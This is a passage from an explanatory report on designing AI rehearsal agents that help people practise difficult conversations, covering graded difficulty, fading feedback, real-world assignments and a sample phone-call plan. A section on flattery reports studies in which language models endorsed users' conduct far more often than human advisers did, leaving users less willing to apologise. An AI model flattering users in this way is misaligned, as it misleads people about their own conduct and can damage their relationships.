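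Rehearsim ran on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are much newer than the models in most of the rehearsal agents with published trials, so better models have not removed the problem. The study was small, had no comparison group and did not follow anyone into a real interview. When the researchers who used Rehearsim rated which aspects of their questions had improved, their ratings matched the changes they had made only 52 per cent of the time, little better than chance, which is another reason to distrust users' own sense of progress.

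People in other professions have similar complaints. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites interviews with teachers who had tutored simulated students and found them too articulate and emotionally unresponsive. According to *Beyond Compliance* (2026), simulated therapy clients are too compliant, while real ones often avoid talking about whatever makes them uncomfortable.

Telling a model to be difficult can produce a caricature. One simulated interviewee in Rehearsim, told to be hesitant, began every answer with "um". A more promising method is to decide how a character will react before writing the line. ResistClient, the system in *Beyond Compliance*, works out why a client might hold back before it writes the reply, and Rehearsal chose the opponent's strategy first for a similar reason. A second model can also check the draft. Ibrahim and colleagues needed this step to remove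 the affirming remarks that tended to appear in their neutral chatbot's first drafts.

*Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which describes a simulated witness for lawyers to question, points out that a simulator must create chances to practise the intended skill as well as being realistic. A realistic stranger at a bus stop might say nothing, which wouldn't help someone learning small talk.

### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

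An agreeable agent can do more harm when the user asks it about a real quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 language models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers then ran three experiments in which people received a reply that either took their side or did not.

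In two of the experiments, participants imagined being someone whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares those who got flattering replies with those who got critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
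|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, adviser labelled AI or human | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the conflict meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In the live chat, the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. In these messages, 75 per cent of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattering ones.

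These experiments measured intentions after a single exchange, not whether people apologised in real life. The critical replies told people they were wrong, which may have made them more willing to apologise, so flattery may have had a smaller effect than the percentages suggest. The participants also weren't rehearsing a conversation. But a person preparing to speak to a sister after a row might well ask the coach who was at fault, and if the coach says "you did nothing wrong", they start the practice less willing to apologise.

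Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so the coach can ask the user, before they rehearse, how the sister would describe the row. The simulated sister shouldn't accept "I'm sorry you were upset" as a full apology.

Flattery influenced people's judgements about equally whether it sounded warm or mechanical, and whether they believed it came from an AI or a human. So a coach can be friendly as long as it is frank, and telling users they are talking to a machine won't protect them from its flattery.

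Evidence from other kinds of decisions is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of choice from economics and the social sciences. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings because the information in it outweighed the flattery, though more flattering versions moved them less. Participants did not prefer the more flattering advice, whereas people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering replies as better and were more inclined to come back. People may want accuracy about an investment but sympathy about a quarrel. A developer who uses user ratings to decide how frank a coach should be therefore risks making it too kind in the situations people practise.

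### Raising the difficulty in steps

Practice should still begin with an easy partner. A frightened user who meets a hostile stranger in the first session may have that fear confirmed. Exposure therapy and the interview simulator VR-JIT both start with easier versions of the situation.

For ordinary conversation, the agent could start by answering fully and waiting patiently. Later it could give short answers, then interrupt or mishear, then sound bored, and finally refuse a request. Adding one difficulty at a time makes it easier to see which one causes trouble.

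What counts as success depends on the difficulty. After an interruption, the user might finish the sentence or let it go. With a bored partner, the user can practise changing the subject or ending the conversation, so an agent that rewards users for talking on would teach them to ignore the other person. After a refusal, the user can practise saying "no problem" and leaving, but an agent that gives in at the fifth request teaches users to pester people.

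Rehearsim's designers suggest that simulated partners give brief or vague answers or misunderstand a term. They also recommend speech, because people show hesitation and impatience through pauses and pace, which typed text can't convey. Ziems and colleagues point to medical schools, which train actors to portray the same patient in the same way for every student. An agent that was equally irritable every time would let users see whether they were handling irritation better or had just met an easier character.

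The trials give little guidance on how difficult an agent can safely make a conversation for a fearful user who is alone. In the virtual exposure trials of Anderson and Bouchard, a therapist controlled the program when a character turned unfriendly. A user at home who becomes too frightened can only close the app, and the relief of escaping may make the next attempt harder.

A safer design would tell the user how hard a scene will be, let them choose the difficulty, and offer a pause, an easier version of the same scene, or an exit. It would also suggest a harder level after two or three calm sessions, since an anxious person might otherwise keep practising with the friendly receptionist for months. It would include impatience and refusal because they have a training purpose, but leave out insults about someone's voice or disability, which don't.

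### A coach that makes itself unnecessary

Feedback is the best-tested part of rehearsal with a simulated partner, largely because of the Lend an Ear experiment. Useful feedback describes what the user did and how it might have affected the other person, and suggests one thing to change. Correcting everything can be discouraging, as one CARE participant found.

A coach can also leave the rewriting to the user. Rewriting their own replies was part of the students' favourite activity in the classroom trial of CARE's spoken version. Louie and colleagues found that students who saw the AI's feedback changed 15 of the 17 replies they reviewed. They blended the AI's suggestion with their own words in ten of these and copied it in only five. Students who reviewed their replies without AI feedback changed five out of ten.

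But students often skipped the writing. They completed it in 16 of the 88 sessions that asked for line-by-line reflection, and in 1 of the 48 that asked about the session as a whole. Most people may do no more than a short exercise on a single sentence.

After several weeks, some students found the feedback repetitive, and 15 of the 25 wanted it to cover different things each week. A coach could stop commenting on a skill once the user has shown it several times with different partners. Seventeen students wanted to hear the patient's side, and this might also suit autistic users who object to being told the "correct" way to talk. The coach should present the patient's side as a possible reaction, since a simulated patient has no feelings to report.

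The agent could fade its feedback by commenting after each conversation at first, then once per session, then only on request. The last practice at each level should have no coach, because the user won't have one in the real conversation. The ClientBot experiment is somewhat encouraging, since part of the benefit outlasted the feedback, but none of the trials described so far compared steady feedback with feedback that fades.

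### Help during a real conversation

Supplying lines while the user is talking to a person is a different job from helping the user practise. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Chatbots Hit The Dating Scene, Becoming The Lovelorn’s Modern-day Cyrano* (2026) reports that the most common use of chatbots in dating is to draft messages to possible partners and interpret their replies. Mehrotra's *The AI-hooked younger generation is sourcing chatbot help even for in-person talks* (2026) reports that young people also use them for face-to-face conversations, and experts warn that this could erode their trust in themselves.

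If an agent tells a user what to say during a date, the date may go well, but the user has practised only copying. For an anxious person, the chatbot can also become a safety behaviour. A rehearsal agent should therefore help before and after a conversation, but not during it.

Some people want an aid rather than training. An autistic employee who uses a chatbot to interpret a manager's emails may not want to learn to do it unaided, and doesn't have to. But it is a problem if a product sold as training helps only while someone is using it.

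### Sending the user back to people

After every few practice sessions, the agent should assign a conversation with a person, giving a day and a purpose, such as "Ask the neighbour about the parcel on Tuesday" rather than "try to be more sociable". The user writes down a prediction beforehand and reports what happened afterwards, much as in the Stockholm course's homework. The progress screen should count conversations with people rather than minutes with the agent.

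A therapist can rank the assignments and notice precautions that the user doesn't mention. A friend can play a stranger on the phone or go along the first time. The Danish STEPS trial involves relatives for a similar purpose. The user should decide what these people can see, because few users will practise freely if a parent can read every failed attempt.

Limits on use are harder to base on evidence. Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier, but no trial has found a safe number of minutes. Noora's ten exercises a day are a sensible model because they give each day's practice a clear end. A rehearsal agent should also have an end date from the start. Its reminders should prompt the user to make the call, not to open the app. It shouldn't say that it missed the user or will be sad when the course is over.

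Erasing the agent's memory between conversations probably won't prevent attachment. In Ibrahim's three-week trial, people felt increasingly understood by both the affirming and the neutral chatbot, even though neither remembered earlier conversations.

An agent also needs a way to tell distress from nerves. If it stops at every sign of discomfort, it teaches avoidance, but it shouldn't keep playing an angry customer while someone panics. The user and the agent could agree on a signal beforehand, such as pressing a button or rating distress at 9 out of 10. When the user gives the signal, the agent would drop the character, say plainly that the exercise is over and help the user contact a person. If the user mentions self-harm, the agent should do this without waiting for the signal and also give the details of a crisis service.

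### How much support each behaviour has

In the table, "tested" means an experiment compared people who had the feature with people who did not. "Inferred" means the support comes from other kinds of training or treatment, and "proposed" means it comes from argument or users' suggestions.

| Agent behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Gives specific feedback on practice | Tested, with simulated partners |
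| Avoids flattery when giving advice | Tested, for intentions after one exchange |
| Has users compare replies and rewrite their own | Tested, but the clear gain was in students' ratings |
| Varies characters and situations | Inferred from behavioural training and exposure |
| Rewards good conduct through the partner's reactions | Inferred from behavioural training |
| Raises difficulty in steps | Inferred from exposure therapy |
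| Reduces feedback over time | Inferred from behavioural training |
| Sets real-life assignments and asks for reports | Inferred from cognitive behavioural therapy |
| Involves a therapist or friend | Inferred from therapy and behavioural training |
| Interrupts, gets bored and refuses | Proposed |
| Gives no lines during real conversations | Proposed |
| Limits sessions and has a planned end | Proposed |
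| Makes no claim to friendship | Proposed |
| Leaves its role when the user is in distress | Proposed |

Even the tested features have not been shown to improve everyday conversations. The proposed ones may still be worth adopting, because a planned end is little trouble for a user and a poor response to panic could do serious harm.

### A six-week plan for phone calls

Suppose Nadia, 29, doesn't answer her phone and asks her brother to call the dentist for her. She knows what to say, but expects to go blank and annoy whoever answers. The following plan is an untested illustration, and its numbers are based on judgement. It wouldn't suit someone who avoids the phone because they can't make out speech on a poor line, since that person needs a dentist who accepts text messages.

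Each session with the agent lasts 15 minutes and takes place by voice.

| Week | Practice with the agent | Coach | Calls to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three sessions with a patient receptionist | One comment after each call | One, to ask a shop when it closes |
| 2 | Three sessions with brisk staff at different businesses | One comment per session | Two, with a simple question in each |
| 3 | Three sessions with people who interrupt or mishear | Only if she asks | Three, including the dentist |
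| 4 | Two sessions with people who sound bored or refuse | Only if she asks | Three, including a request that may fail |
| 5 | One session with an unannounced mix | None | Four, including a chat with a friend |
| 6 | None | None | Five, whatever the week requires |

In total she spends three hours with the agent and makes 18 real calls. She may rehearse each call once until week 5, when she stops rehearsing so that she doesn't come to depend on it. Before each real call she writes down what she expects, for instance "he'll sigh and hang up", and afterwards she writes down what happened. Her brother agrees to stop making calls for her from week 3, except in an emergency.

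She takes the tests for levels 1 to 3 before the plan starts and again after week 6. Her phone's call log shows how many calls she made in the month before the plan, so she has a starting figure for level 4 right away.

| Level of the transfer ladder | Measure |
|---|---|
| 1. Practised task | Booking an appointment with the receptionist from week 1, without help |
| 2. New conversation with an agent | Reporting a lost bag to a character she hasn't met |
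| 3. Staged conversation with a human | Phoning a friend's colleague who plays a plumber, then rates how easy the call was to follow |
| 4. Everyday behaviour | Calls made, answered and handed to her brother each week |
| 5. Lasting outcomes | Three months later, whether she sees a dentist regularly and still makes her own calls |

For level 3, a different colleague takes the second call and isn't told whether it comes before or after the training. If Nadia does well with the agent but not with the colleague, she needs more practice with people. If she manages the staged call but the log doesn't change, she can make calls but is still avoiding them, so more simulated calls are unlikely to help. More calls in the log wouldn't prove that the agent caused the increase, because the 18 real calls might have had the same effect without it.

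She stops the simulated calls with the agent after week 5, whatever the scores are, or sooner if she makes all her planned calls for two weeks running without rehearsing any of them. She also stops if she makes fewer than half of her planned calls for two weeks running. In that case, she makes the next real call with her brother in the room, and asks a therapist for help if that fails. She stops the whole plan and talks to a doctor or therapist if she starts avoiding more calls than before, or if panic after a session hasn't passed by the next day.
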